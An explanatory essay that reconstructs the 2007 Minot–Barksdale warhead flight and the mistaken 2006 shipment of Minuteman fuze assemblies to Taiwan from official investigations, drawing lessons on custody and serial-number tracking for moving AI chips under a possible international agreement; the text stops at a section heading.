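# Custody failures in moving nuclear weapons and components, and what they imply for shipping AI chips

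## How US nuclear weapons and their parts were tracked and moved

In August 2007 a US Air Force B-52 bomber carried six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Neither the people who loaded the missiles nor the crew who flew them knew the warheads were there. In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that in 2006 it had sent Taiwan four fuze assemblies from Minuteman nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. Official investigations of the two events produced an unusually full public account of how a strict system for guarding dangerous objects can lose track of them, although censors blacked out much of the Taiwan report.

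That account is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals for an international AI agreement would have states gather AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, into a limited number of declared and monitored sites. This would require moving the chips and knowing at every step which ones were in transit.

### Custody, stock numbers and serial numbers

Custody is the responsibility for holding, guarding and transferring an item, and at any moment it rests with a named person or unit. The Air Force's rules used the word in much the same sense. *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (Donald, 2008), the report of an inquiry led by Admiral Kirkland Donald, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, cites an Air Force instruction on the subject. The instruction made the service's major commands responsible for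 "custody procedures", meaning control, movement, transfer and access, for both weapons and their components. The report found that the same instruction also gave overlapping duties to other offices, so Air Force leaders could not agree on who was ultimately responsible for nuclear safety and control.

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item and when, with both sides confirming each transfer. A sender's note that a crate went out on Tuesday is evidence only that it left that day. Until the recipient signs for the crate and the sender receives the signature, nobody can show where it is.

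The record also has to identify the item, and military supply uses two numbers to do this. A stock number identifies a type of item. The helicopter batteries that Taiwan ordered had the stock number 6140-01-290-6554, as did every other battery of that model. A serial number identifies one individual object. If a clerk records the wrong object under a valid stock number, a count of the boxes on the shelf will still match the records. Only a serial-number inventory, in which someone checks the number on each item against the records, is likely to expose the error.

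The DoW Inspector General (2026), which audits what the US government now calls the Department of War, followed up on emergency arms shipments to Taiwan. It found that staff had met every packaging and accountability requirement for the M16 rifles on one flight, all of which had serial numbers, but had not properly packaged, labelled or accounted for equipment without serial numbers. Serial numbers probably do not explain the whole difference, since people take more care with rifles anyway.

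### Cruise missiles and their payloads

The missile in the Minot case was the AGM-129 Advanced Cruise Missile, a pilotless jet that a B-52 releases in flight. It could carry a nuclear warhead or an inert, test or training device, and crews could swap one for another. Six missiles travelled together on a pylon, a mounting that hangs under the bomber's wing, and a B-52 carried one pylon under each wing.

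In 2007 the Air Force was moving these missiles from Minot, home of the 5th Bomb Wing, to Barksdale, home of the 2nd Bomb Wing. Technicians at Minot were to remove the warheads, and B-52s were to fly some of the missiles south without them, which the Air Force called tactical ferry. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, set out the correct procedure for such a move in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

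A missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without. To tell them apart, a person had to look through a small observation window for the appropriate markings, according to *Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's Air University. Both kinds could also be stored in the same building. The Air Force had forbidden this until at least 1992, and Spencer and colleagues found no record of when the ban lapsed. Instead, the Air Force required crews to make any pylon with non-nuclear payloads easy to recognise. Crews had once put placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but the Defense Science Board could find no written directive specifying how to mark the pylons.

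Before anyone did other work in the storage building, the breakout crew, the team that opens it, had to establish the status of every weapon inside by finding out which payload each missile held and whether it was in a safe condition. This took about 45 minutes when done properly. A build-up sheet listed the pylon by its number and the missiles and warheads by serial number. Next, a convoy crew verified the payloads again and hitched the trailer to a tow vehicle. At the aircraft, the crew chief, who looks after the bomber on the ground, verified them before accepting the load. The load crew mounted the pylons and checked each missile's status, and the flight crew then had to inspect every missile on both pylons before accepting the aircraft. On arrival, the other base's convoy crew looked through the windows again.

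Investigators disagree about how far these rules applied to missiles believed to carry no warheads. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed the directives and checklists and talked with leaders of the bomber wings, found a single checklist that covered every payload. Spencer and colleagues write that the Minot crew chief had no technical requirement to check each missile, because the mission was supposed to be non-nuclear and the rules for such missions were much looser. They add that a Minot crew chief with no training in nuclear weapons signed for the missiles under local procedure, while at Barksdale a load team chief with nuclear knowledge signed. The Board's reading of the documents is probably the safer guide to what headquarters intended, though the Board also found widespread confusion among the crews. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the procedure was flawed from the start,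 because crews could skip the check whenever they believed a missile was inert, even if they were wrong.

In earlier years, each time a weapon passed from breakout crew to convoy crew to crew chief to flight crew, both parties physically checked the serial numbers and signed a formal document. By 2007 the Air Force had dropped this procedure for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of intercontinental ballistic missiles. Officials told the Defense Science Board that this was because missile warheads regularly leave the base for their silos, whereas bomber weapons move only within the base, for exercises. That reasoning makes sense for exercises but fits tactical ferry flights poorly, because a ferry flight takes a nuclear-capable missile off the base and halfway across the country, and is routine only because the missile carries no warhead.

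### The Minuteman forward section

The objects that went to Taiwan were parts of the Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile. Its warhead travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it on the way back through the atmosphere. The Mk-12 forward section assembly is the front part of one model of that shell. It holds a battery-powered fuze that sends the electrical signal to set off the warhead at the right height above the target, according to Arms Control Today's *Taiwan Fuse Shipment Reveals Nuclear Security Gaps*. The assembly contains no nuclear material, so no one had to treat it as a nuclear weapon, but its design was still classified because the missiles were on alert.

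For decades the Air Force had nonetheless tracked the forward section alongside the weapons. A logistics centre in San Antonio, Texas, ran a dedicated database for nuclear equipment that recorded each forward section's serial number, and it kept classified parts in a separate warehouse area. Its nuclear directorate managed 11,796 types of items for the Air Force. In 1995 a government commission recommended closing the centre. Responsibility then moved elsewhere, and a July 1999 memorandum abolished the special category and put the parts into ordinary supply management. In 2008 Air Force headquarters told Donald that it regarded the forward section as a service spare, which the standard base supply system controlled like other spares.

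F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming was one of three bases that operated Minuteman missiles. Hill Air Force Base in Utah housed the missile's engineering and repair organisations. One of these, the 526th ICBM Systems Group, included the item managers, the officials who decide where stocks of a given part are held and when they move. Hill also had a warehouse run by the Defense Logistics Agency rather than the Air Force. The agency buys, stores and distributes supplies for all the services. The warehouse was one of its 26 depots worldwide, and a private contractor, EG&G, did the work inside. The agency's operation was much larger than San Antonio's. Two of its supply centres together managed about three million types of item, from electronic components to aircraft parts.

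A forward section moved through this system much like any other spare part, with extra steps because it was secret. Twice a year a computer program compared stocks across the Air Force and generated transfer orders to even them out. An item manager could also order a base to send parts back. The base's shipping office packed the part and marked its stock number on the outside of the container. A commercial carrier could then transport it. In March 2005, for example, a special Federal Express ground service delivered a consignment of forward sections to F.E. Warren. The depot at Hill had one delivery address for classified goods and another for everything else. If the stock number was missing from the container, the receiving staff had to open it and identify the contents.

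Secret items also needed a receipt. The papers travelled inside the container, so the recipient had to open it, compare the contents with the documents, sign, and send the signed copy back to the sender. The Defense Logistics Agency's rules and Spencer and colleagues both describe this procedure, and the latter add that a sender who got no receipt had to follow up. The agency's depots kept the completed forms for two years. They also held advance notices of classified shipments on the way, so staff could check arrivals against them.

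A recipient who found the wrong goods in a box could file a discrepancy report, a form for notifying the supply system of an incorrect shipment. For a foreign buyer such as Taiwan, the US Army command that handled the sale passed the complaint on. Periodic counts were another check, but EG&G's contract allowed the warehouse to leave obsolete and excess stock out of its quarterly reconciliations, Arms Control Today reported, citing an Air Force audit. Parts that a base returned as surplus could therefore go uncounted for a long time.

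### Accidents, incidents and the "bent spear"

US forces report mishaps with nuclear weapons under code words, usually "broken arrow" for an accident. The *Military dictionary* entry defines an accident as an unexpected event that results in an unauthorised launch or use that could start a war; a detonation or fire; radioactive contamination; the theft, loss or destruction of a weapon or a radiological part of one; or a danger to the public. Theft, seizure or loss also has its own code word, "empty quiver". Under the formats in *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, the lowest level of command involved reports such a case directly to the Pentagon's command centre, at the highest message priority. "Faded giant" covers events involving reactors and other radiological sources. The least serious category is "dull sword", the Air Force's term for minor incidents with weapons, components or systems,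 according to Wikipedia's *United States military nuclear incident terminology*.

A "bent spear" is a serious event with a nuclear weapon, worse than a minor incident but short of an accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* classifies the Minot flight as one. The label fits in that nobody stole the six warheads, nothing burned or leaked, and they ended the day on another Air Force base. But it is debatable, because for many hours the Air Force did not know where the warheads were, and neither the definition of a bent spear nor that of an accident specifies how long a weapon must be missing before it counts as lost.

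The label is a poor measure of how badly custody failed because it is based on the harm done, and a flight can end without harm even if every check failed. The magazine traces the terms to a Pentagon directive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Nuclear Accident and Incident Response Team* (2008) lists that directive as guidance on public affairs and lists a separate manual for event reports. The categories determine whom a commander must tell and what the Pentagon says to the press.

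### Several checks on one item

Both systems are meant to prevent a single mistake from losing an item. A live warhead left Minot unnoticed only because the breakout crew, the convoy crew, the crew chief and the flight crew all missed it, although any of them could have seen it through the window. A forward section went missing between F.E. Warren and Hill only because the depot failed to identify the part and the base failed to ask about its receipt.

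Several crews checking in turn are much less likely to miss a warhead than one crew is, if their mistakes are independent. If, for illustration, each of four crews overlooks a warhead one time in a hundred, all four will overlook the same warhead one time in a hundred million. But if each crew tends to trust the one before it, all four will miss it far more often, and perhaps almost as often as a single crew would.

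The supply system had less of this protection than one might expect from its many forms. The depot stored, counted and issued each part according to what a clerk at the receiving dock took the box to contain. A separate ledger of serial numbers, like the one in San Antonio, would have given the Air Force a second record to check against the depot's. Donald found that neither the Air Force nor the Defense Logistics Agency kept one.

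## Six nuclear cruise missiles flown from Minot to Barksdale, 2007

Unlike the supply depots, the munitions squadron at Minot had a second record to check against. On the morning of 29 August 2007, its tracking software correctly listed nuclear warheads in the six missiles on pylon G2203. The controller on duty did not check the software, and a team towed the pylon to the bomber.

*Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, by Major General Douglas Raaberg, is the fullest account. The head of Air Combat Command, the headquarters above both bomb wings, appointed Raaberg the day after the flight, and he interviewed more than seventy people that September. Censors removed most names and some passages, but the released text still traces the pylon's movements almost minute by minute. The Defense Science Board and Spencer and colleagues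 later retold the story, and the three accounts differ in places.

### How the wrong pylon got onto the schedule

Air Combat Command ordered the ferry flights in March 2007 after comparing them with overland transport. Flying would take eight months instead of twenty-four, save $1.6 million and avoid 27,600 hours of extra handling and testing. The two wings could fly a mission every other week, alternating the starting base. The flight of 30 August was to carry twelve missiles, all with inert payloads.

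The original plan paired pylon G2203 with pylon G2377. The squadron settled details like this in weekly meetings, using PowerPoint slides prepared by a very junior airman, and on 16 August the section representatives signed off on a schedule listing those two pylons. Raaberg concluded that the noncommissioned officer who ran the weapons maintenance shop probably then changed the plan. He wanted to send G2358 instead of G2203 because, according to the Defense Science Board, the missiles on G2358 had parts closer to their expiry dates. Spencer and colleagues say he wanted to avoid an upcoming periodic inspection, which may be the same reason.

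The schedulers entered the change in the detailed list of jobs but did not update the slides. Technicians therefore prepared G2358, and the log for 21 August shows it in the maintenance building alongside G2377. G2203 stayed in its shelter with its warheads. The next day the squadron drew up the schedule for the week of the flight, with slides that listed G2203 and G2377 to go to the aircraft. The munitions operations officer signed the schedule. At the last planning meeting, on 23 August, people were in a hurry because a planned power outage was about to start in the building. One of them noted G2203 and G2377 and copied the numbers onto a whiteboard in the weapons handling office.

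Raaberg complains that nobody followed the printed schedule. Spencer and colleagues write that airmen avoided it because it was complex and might raise classification problems. The complaint is fair for the week of 20 August, when the printed job list was right and the slides were wrong. But by the week of the flight, the schedule approved by the wing commander also named G2203. Raaberg's report is inconsistent on this point. In one passage, the printed schedule still names G2358 for 30 August, but in the passages that trace the schedules week by week, it does not. If the week-by-week passages are right, the team that fetched G2203 was following the wing's written instructions, and reading that week's schedule more carefully would not have prevented the mistake.

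The outgoing production superintendent was best placed to notice the mistake because he knew the whole plan. But he was about to retire, was training a replacement he had doubts about, and had missed the important meetings of the final weeks.

### The storage shelters, 29 August

One handling team at Minot did the work of both the breakout crew and the convoy crew. At 8:20 a.m. the team opened the shelter that held pylon G2377 and moved the pylon outside. G2377 had a letter-size sheet of paper on each side reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE". At 8:49 the team opened another shelter, which held G2203 and four other pylons. By 9:12 G2203 was also outside, with no paper on it.

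To check the missiles' status, two people had to shine a flashlight through each small, diamond-shaped window and read the label inside. They also had to confirm that each missile was undamaged, was not leaking fuel and showed a "safe" indication.

As far as Raaberg could establish, nobody did any of this for the payloads on G2203. The shelter had been open for only 22 minutes when the pylon left, too short a time to check five pylons properly. The sergeant who had taken charge testified that he told two colleagues to check G2203 while he and another airman checked the other four. He did not see anyone at G2203 with a flashlight or a checklist, so he asked whether the pylon was "good to go" and was told that it was. One of the two colleagues, who was new to the job, denied receiving the instruction, and Raaberg found him credible. The driver who towed G2377 admitted that he had skipped his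 own check because he was sure he had a ferry load, which he did.

Minot had a small warning two months earlier. On 25 June evaluators tested a two-person handling crew there without notice, and the crew failed on shelter access and on the missile status check. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on 29 August.

A much better warning came by telephone while the team was still at the shelters. The head of the maintenance bay, where technicians prepared missiles for ferrying, told the assistant chief of the handling section that G2203 had never been through her shop and was not ready to go. He said he would get back to her. He could not find G2203 in the ferry schedule on a shared computer drive, so he called the team at the shelter. The man there told him that he was looking at the wrong schedule and that the number was on the whiteboard. The assistant chief checked another schedule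 and his notes from the whiteboard, found G2203, and let the move continue. He never called the bay chief back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if he had.

This man did more checking than anyone else at Minot that morning and still reached the wrong answer. He had a witness with first-hand knowledge and a schedule that matched her account. A second schedule and a whiteboard contradicted them, but both were very probably based on the uncorrected slides, so he counted two confirmations when he had something closer to one. He didn't need to weigh this evidence at all, because the team was standing next to the missiles and could have looked inside.

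The last safeguard before a pylon went out on the road was munitions control, the office that has to know the location and status of every nuclear weapon on the base. Its controller had to verify what was on a pylon before permitting a move. He could have used the tracking software or the pylon's build-up sheet, but he gave permission without using either. He testified that controllers did not normally verify status at the time of a move and that nobody had trained him to do so for ferry loads. His supervisor admitted that he had never trained his controllers to do it. Elsewhere in the report, Raaberg writes that controllers had received this training, which contradicts the testimony he collected. The build-up sheet was also missing from G2203's paperwork, although the ferry order required it to travel with the pylon.

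According to *Sequence of Events*, an Air Force timeline of the two days, the trailers left the storage area at 9:25 a.m. and reached the aircraft by 9:44. Spencer and colleagues write that nobody examined them at a security checkpoint on the way because everyone presumed the load was non-nuclear. Surveillance cameras photographed both pylons, one with its paper signs and one without.

Spencer and colleagues also write that there were two trailers with two pylons on each, which looks like a mistake. That would make twenty-four missiles, double the number they give for the flight, and Raaberg describes one pylon per trailer.

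### Loading and preflight

Accounts differ about whether the crew chief had to check the payloads at the aircraft. Spencer and colleagues think no rule required the check, but they still count its omission as one of six main mistakes. The released version of Raaberg's report describes no crew-chief check. Senator Carl Levin did not include one either when he went through the missed checks at a hearing in February 2008, and the Air Force general who was testifying called his list "pretty accurate" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008). The check may well have existed on paper, as the Defense Science Board found, but probably no one on the flight line at Minot thought it was their job.

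The load crew worked from 10:14 a.m. to 5:12 p.m. to attach the two pylons. Its manuals required it to test the missile systems and confirm that the arming device on every missile showed a white S on a green background, meaning safe. They did not require it to look at the payloads. The crew checked all twelve missiles and all passed, because the indicator gives the same reading whether a missile holds a warhead or a dummy. The load crew seems to be the only group at Minot that did everything on its checklist.

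The loaded bomber stood at Minot overnight. Its crew, from Barksdale's 96th Bomb Squadron, arrived at 6:45 a.m. on 30 August. The radar navigator, who is responsible for the weapons, looked at a single missile on the right-hand pylon, G2377, instead of all twelve. It held the inert payload that belonged there. The aircraft commander was also supposed to confirm that the aircraft's forms recorded a complete weapons check, but did not look for the entry.

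The navigator told Raaberg that crews learned to do only a spot check. Leaders of Barksdale's operations group confirmed that some in the squadron thought this had become a habit. Most witnesses said that even a spot check had to cover both pylons.

The crew was also too small. A B-52 normally flies with five people, two of them navigators, and according to Spencer and colleagues both navigators must verify the missiles when a load is nuclear. Barksdale sent three people, only one of them a navigator. The ferry order called for a crew qualified in the nuclear mission, but the pilot was not qualified, and none of the three had ever touched a real missile of this kind. A member of the operations group told Raaberg, "we're only ferrying 'carcasses' from point A to point B". Minot had written and shared a course to teach its own crews to check each missile's payload, but Barksdale's version said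 little about the navigator's duties.

### What one look was worth

The aircraft carried twelve missiles, six of them nuclear, so a navigator who checked one at random would have a 50 percent chance of finding a warhead. Checking two at random would raise the chance to about 77 percent (1 − 6/12 × 5/11). Checking one on each pylon would always find a warhead, because all six hung on the same pylon. The navigator on this flight would have caught the mistake by also checking one missile under the other wing.

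Checking all six missiles on the right-hand pylon would have given the same chance of catching the error as checking one, because once the first missile turned out to be inert, checking the other five would have added no information.

All this assumes that every missile on a pylon carries the same kind of payload. The odds would look very different if a maintenance error had left a live warhead on only one of the twelve missiles.

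| Missiles checked | Chance of finding six warheads, all on one pylon | Chance of finding a single warhead among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 50% | 8% |
| Two at random | 77% | 17% |
| One on each pylon | 100% | 17% |
| All six on one pylon, picked at random | 50% | 50% |
| All twelve | 100% | 100% |

A spot check is reliable only if errors cluster the way the checker expects. The witnesses who said that checking one missile per pylon was enough were right about this error but would have been badly wrong about the other error. The best argument for the written rule to check all twelve missiles is that it doesn't depend on how errors cluster. Following it takes a walk around two pylons with a flashlight.

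### The flight and the discovery

The bomber took off at 8:40 a.m., flew more than 1,400 miles and landed at Barksdale at 11:23. Spencer and colleagues date the flight to 31 August, but the evidence strongly supports 30 August, the date given by Raaberg, the Defense Science Board and the Air Force timeline. On 5 September a Pentagon spokesman said the transfer took place "last Thursday", which was 30 August (Gilmore, 2007, *Air Force Investigates Alleged Nuke Transfer, Pentagon Spokesman Says*). An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had notified Defense Secretary Robert Gates early on 31 August of a transfer the day before.

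Spencer and colleagues write that the aircraft then sat unguarded on the ramp for nine hours before anyone unloaded it. By the official timeline, unloading began at 7:20 p.m., about eight hours after landing, and the crew found the warheads between 8:37 and 8:50, so nine hours is roughly the time from landing to discovery. Base personnel then posted security, and by 11:00 p.m. the pylon was in a storage structure. The six warheads had been out of their shelter for about thirty-five and a half hours without anyone knowing where they were. Levin told the Senate hearing that it was over thirty-six, which fits if the count starts when the team opened the first shelter.

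The Barksdale handling crew found the six warheads when they came to tow the pylons into storage. They looked through the window of each missile, as their checklist required, and alerted their leaders.

The Barksdale crew had no special equipment or tip-off, and they expected inert missiles, just as everyone at Minot had. They were doing the same job as Minot's tow drivers, under what the Defense Science Board took to be the same rules. Unlike the drivers, they carried out the check without first asking themselves whether it was needed. Raaberg credits Barksdale's maintenance side with good discipline, including a single schedule used by line workers, supervisors and leaders, and he believes this discipline would have caught Minot's scheduling error too. That is plausible, but Barksdale's wing had failed a nuclear inspection in 2005, partly over how its people entered and controlled nuclear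 shelters. Perhaps that failure made the handling crews more careful, though nothing in the investigations shows it.

Raaberg also thinks a Minot aircrew would have found the warheads before take-off. Minot always flew a full crew on these missions and had trained its people in the payload check. If he is right, the error could happen only when a weak schedule at one base coincided with a weak preflight at the other.

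In its first internal report of the incident, the Air Force predicted no press interest, as Spencer and colleagues note, but service members leaked the story to the *Military Times*, which ran it on 5 September. On 19 October, Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne announced a "one-time exception" to the policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007).

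### What was at risk

Each warhead had about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, Levin said at the hearing. But a nuclear explosion was not a realistic danger. Raaberg found that the crew could not arm or launch the missiles and that nobody had compromised the codes. After engine start, the navigator confirmed electronically that the missiles were off and safe, and did not power them up again.

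The crew could, however, have dropped the missiles. A B-52 in trouble can shed weight by releasing single missiles or a whole pylon, and the missiles would have fallen in a safe state. But because the crew thought the missiles were dummies, they would have had less reason to hesitate or to choose where to drop them. People on the ground would not have known what had landed near them.

The sharpest dispute at the hearing was over whether that could have spread plutonium, which is highly toxic. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, the Air Force's operations chief, agreed with one senator that the public had never been in danger, then told Levin that he did not know whether a warhead could release plutonium if it smashed into the ground. Larry Welch, a retired general who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, testified that plutonium could not escape unless the warhead's conventional explosive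 detonated, and that he could not imagine how a fall would cause that. Levin and another senator pointed to a 1966 aircraft collision over Spain that had scattered plutonium across a wide area.

The Air Force replied in writing that the W80 warhead on these missiles contains a less sensitive explosive than older weapons did, which decomposes in a fire instead of detonating. It conceded a "very small, albeit not zero" probability that crushing or puncture in a crash could release plutonium, and said that some of the plutonium might melt in a long fire. The danger to the public was therefore remote, but the Air Force gave no number for it, and its written assurance was weaker than the one Darnell had first given.

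The official claims about security hold up less well. Major General Richard Newton (2007), in *U.S. DOD Briefing on B-52 Munitions and the 'Bent Spear' Incident*, told reporters that the weapons had never left the custody of airmen and "were never unsecured". Four months later Darnell admitted to the Senate Armed Services Committee that Minot had not posted the additional guards that nuclear weapons on a flight line require. Barksdale seems not to have posted them either until the evening. The bomber was on an Air Force base whenever it was on the ground, so "unguarded" means without the extra protection for nuclear weapons. Presumably not just anyone could walk up to it. Welch explained that the extra protection matters, even though a warhead is hard to set off by accident, because someone who got hold of one could deliberately detonate its conventional explosive and scatter the plutonium.

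Darnell told Levin that by custody he had meant only that the weapons never left the aircraft. That is physical possession, not custody, because nobody who held the warheads from the morning of 29 August to the following evening knew they had them.

### How the procedures had loosened

Most of the gaps in procedure existed before the 2007 mistake. The Defense Science Board found that the B-52 bases had simplified their procedures over the years to work faster, and that nobody above wing level had properly reviewed the changes. The wider reasons for this simplification lie in how the Air Force ran its nuclear forces after the Cold War.

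To save time, crews had taken to hitching up the trailer during the 45-minute status check in the shelter, and they did so again on 29 August. Some witnesses told Raaberg that in such a combined operation a tow driver could skip his own look at the payload as long as he confirmed that the others had done theirs. Under that practice, a question to the others replaces the driver's own check. Combining the steps also means that anyone who finds a problem has to stop a job already under way, with a driver waiting, which is harder than not starting it.

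Verification had also become less strict. The crews' checklists told them to verify which payload was installed, but the Defense Science Board met people who did not take this to mean physically looking. Spencer and colleagues report that the load crew's checklist had once included the missile status check, but that someone removed it during the previous ten years. They could not tell whether headquarters ever knew.

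The Air Force had also stopped using signatures to transfer bomber weapons, although Raaberg found a 1978 version of the form still on its forms website. As far as he knew, nobody used it. The only person accountable by signature for the warheads was a junior officer who kept the stockpile accounts. That officer told Raaberg that commanders were not accountable in the same way.

A signed transfer might have stopped the pylon, depending on what the signers checked. G2203 was the pylon on the wing's schedule, so a crew comparing the number on the pylon or the missiles with the schedule would have found a match. Only the payloads were wrong. The old procedure would have worked if it made each signer look inside the missile, or compare the warhead serial numbers on the build-up sheet with a ferry list that should have had none. If the signers had relied on the whiteboard, several people would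 have signed a false record.

Spencer and colleagues describe an old ban on mixed storage, but Raaberg writes that mixed storage was normal even under Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers until 1992, and that its regulations allowed it as long as the unit clearly separated the loads. Both accounts could be partly right if a general ban had exceptions for missiles awaiting tests, training or ferry flights. Raaberg's seems more likely because he was writing about the regulations and names the current one. If he is right, the lapse of a ban did little to cause the error, and the weak point was the marking meant to keep mixed loads apart.

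By 2007 that marking was a sheet of paper or two. Raaberg found that airmen at Minot were inconsistent about how many sheets to use and where to tape them, and that no rule specified who could remove them before a flight. The paper also marked the harmless pylons rather than the live ones. G2203 correctly had no sign, because nobody had prepared it for ferrying, so Spencer and colleagues are wrong to list the failure to label the trailer as the first mistake of the day. The lack of a sign was an accurate warning, but a crew had to notice that the sign was absent. If someone forgets to put a sign on an inert pylon, it looks like a live one, and people who often see unmarked inert pylons will stop worrying about unmarked live ones. In January 2008 the Air Force ordered bases to store nuclear and non-nuclear missiles separately, according to the Arms Control Association's *Air Force Issues New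 Nuclear Weapons Procedures*.

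## Four Minuteman fuze assemblies sent to Taiwan as helicopter batteries, 2005 to 2008

In January 2008, when the Air Force ordered its bases to keep nuclear and non-nuclear cruise missiles apart, four forward sections from Minuteman missiles had been in a military depot in Tainan, Taiwan, for more than a year. Taiwan had already complained that it had received the wrong goods, but the American officials who handled the complaint thought it was about batteries.

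The public record of how the parts reached Taiwan is less complete than the record of the Minot flight. Donald sent a secret report to Defense Secretary Gates in May 2008. Jeffrey Lewis's arms control website later obtained a censored copy through a freedom-of-information request and posted all of its nearly 200 pages, as he describes in *Donald Report*. The censors had removed most of the timeline for 2005, when the crucial mistakes happened. Spencer and colleagues give a step-by-step account of those months. They interviewed more than a hundred people for their study but cite no source for this passage, and some of their details conflict with Donald's. The two accounts mostly agree on what went wrong.

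### Ten out and four back

In February 2005 the Air Force's stock-levelling program calculated that F.E. Warren needed eleven forward sections. The base had one, so the program generated an order for ten more. They arrived in March, and base staff received them correctly and put them in the segregated storage for controlled items.

Four days later, an item manager at Hill, three months into the job, decided that F.E. Warren had too many fuze assemblies and told it to send four to the depot at Hill. It is unclear why. Sending four would have left the base with seven against a calculated need of eleven, so either the calculation or the manager was probably wrong. Spencer and colleagues do not include this order in their list of five mistakes, and an item manager had the authority to give it. But it meant that four secret parts were shipped again within a week, and people lost track of them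 on this second trip.

Air Force Secretary Wynne later said that the service had declared the parts surplus in March 2005, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken ICBM Parts Shipment Under Scrutiny*. This is odd, because the same supply system had just sent the parts to the base to fill a shortage.

### Labels, old and new

F.E. Warren's shipping office packed the four parts to ship to Hill but did not properly mark the stock number on the outside of the containers. The papers were inside, so a clerk could read only the outer label without opening the containers.

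Donald's team inspected containers in storage in 2008 and found several ways such labels could be wrong. The forward sections travelled in reusable containers, and people who reused one often left the old markings on it. Some containers at Hill held forward sections but were marked with the stock number of the empty barrel. Others were marked with the number of the special packaging instruction, the document that explains how to pack the part, and that number looks much like a stock number. The packaging instruction for the Mk-12 forward section required packers to put its number on the outside of the container, but an Air Force regulation forbade this on classified shipments.

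Other paperwork at Hill was faulty too. In January 2005 the missile repair shop there cited the wrong packing manual in its work papers for five Mk-12 forward sections. At some point the missile's engineering office also told staff by e-mail to re-mark the containers, bypassing the formal procedure for technical instructions. No public source connects either lapse to the four parts that went to Taiwan, but Donald concluded that shipping errors similar to those his team found at Hill and the three missile bases had contributed to the mistaken shipment.

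### An address ten years out of date

The four parts also went to the wrong section of the depot. Until 1995 the Air Force ran its own receiving dock at Hill and used one delivery code, FB2029, for everything that arrived, classified or not. It then merged its shipping, receiving and warehousing there with those of the Defense Logistics Agency, which introduced SW3210 for unclassified goods and SW3220 for classified ones.

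Bases used an Air Force computer system to look up where to return parts, and item managers had to keep its addresses current. The managers responsible for the forward section never replaced the old address, FB2029, with SW3220. A base that followed the system in 2005 would have sent a secret part to an address that dated from when a single dock received everything.

The released version of Donald's report does not state that the four parts travelled under the old code. Spencer and colleagues write that the parts ended up in the unclassified warehouse, as one would expect if they had travelled under that code. The new item manager deserves little blame for an address that others had left unchanged for ten years. The neglect was not limited to Hill. In July 2006 inspectors at the Air Force's logistics centre in Oklahoma City found that item managers there did not know how to open or update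 the same system.

Putting the assemblies in the wrong building mattered because workers used to ordinary spares are more likely to see an unmarked container as a nuisance. People who handle secret goods all day know that there should be a receipt in the box.

### How a missile part became a battery

Depot staff did not open the containers when they arrived, even though the stock number was missing. Donald found that in 2008 EG&G, the warehouse contractor, was still breaking the rule on opening such containers.

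The depot should also have sent F.E. Warren a discrepancy report about the missing markings. By July 2005, an Air Force audit had found that EG&G was not filing these reports when it should. In response, a joint council was to ask the Defense Logistics Agency to follow the procedure, but three years later Donald found that EG&G still did not file the reports consistently. If the depot had sent one in March 2005, the base would have learned that its four containers had arrived and that nobody knew what was in them.

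F.E. Warren got no receipt because it was inside the unopened containers. The base was supposed to ask about it but never did. F.E. Warren believed the parts had gone to Hill, while the depot did not know that any forward sections had arrived. As with the warheads that left Minot, nobody had effective custody of the parts, in this case for the next three years.

The depot could also have caught the mistake by checking its file of advance notices for classified shipments. Donald's team found that the file was not in date order and that nobody removed notices after the goods arrived. It is not public whether F.E. Warren sent a notice about the four parts. If it did, the notice would have been mixed in with those for shipments that had arrived safely, with nothing to mark it as overdue.

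Spencer and colleagues write that warehouse workers later tried to scan the barcode on the outside, but for unknown reasons the scan didn't produce a stock number. The barcode may have held a packaging number or an old container number, like those Donald's team found on other containers. The workers then went by the hazard classification and settled on the stock number of a helicopter battery, marked the unopened goods with it, and shelved them.

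Spencer and colleagues call the choice of a battery stock number arbitrary, which is probably a little unfair. The fuze in a forward section runs on a battery, so a hazard label on the container may well have indicated one. About a year later the depot stored another forward section under the stock number of a different battery, and two random guesses would be unlikely to both be batteries. Donald's report also suggests that the workers had little other information. The Air Force's catalogue did not list the Mk-12 forward section as hazardous, so the depot had no safety data sheet for it. Donald notes that one would have been available in March 2005 if the Air Force had listed the part and EG&G had been checking for such sheets.

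If this is right, the clerk made a reasonable inference from the only clue on the box, but the result was worse than a blank label. Someone might eventually have become curious about an unidentified container, but anyone who compared this one's stock number with its hazard marking would have found that both indicated a battery.

### The shipment to Tainan

On 16 June 2006 the depot received Taiwan's order for four helicopter batteries. Spencer and colleagues write that Taiwan had asked for 135 batteries in 2005, so the four may have been one instalment of a larger purchase. They also write that the depot shipped the parts in June 2006, but Donald says the shipment began on 1 August. Donald's date is more likely to be right because his team examined the records and the Air Force's announcement also gives August.

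The worker who took the four containers off the shelf followed the order, since the number on it matched the number on the containers. Apparently nobody looked inside, though anyone who had would have seen the mistake. According to Arms Control Today, Wynne told reporters that the fuzes do not even look like the batteries Taiwan had ordered.

After that the fuze assemblies travelled as ordinary export goods. Three reached the aviation depot in Tainan on 25 October 2006, twelve weeks after the shipment began. The fourth arrived on 9 November, so the parts were in at least two places for about two weeks. Donald lists all four as serviceable, the code for stock that a depot can issue without restriction. The only paper on the outside describing these nuclear warhead parts would have been a bill of sale for batteries.

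### A complaint about batteries

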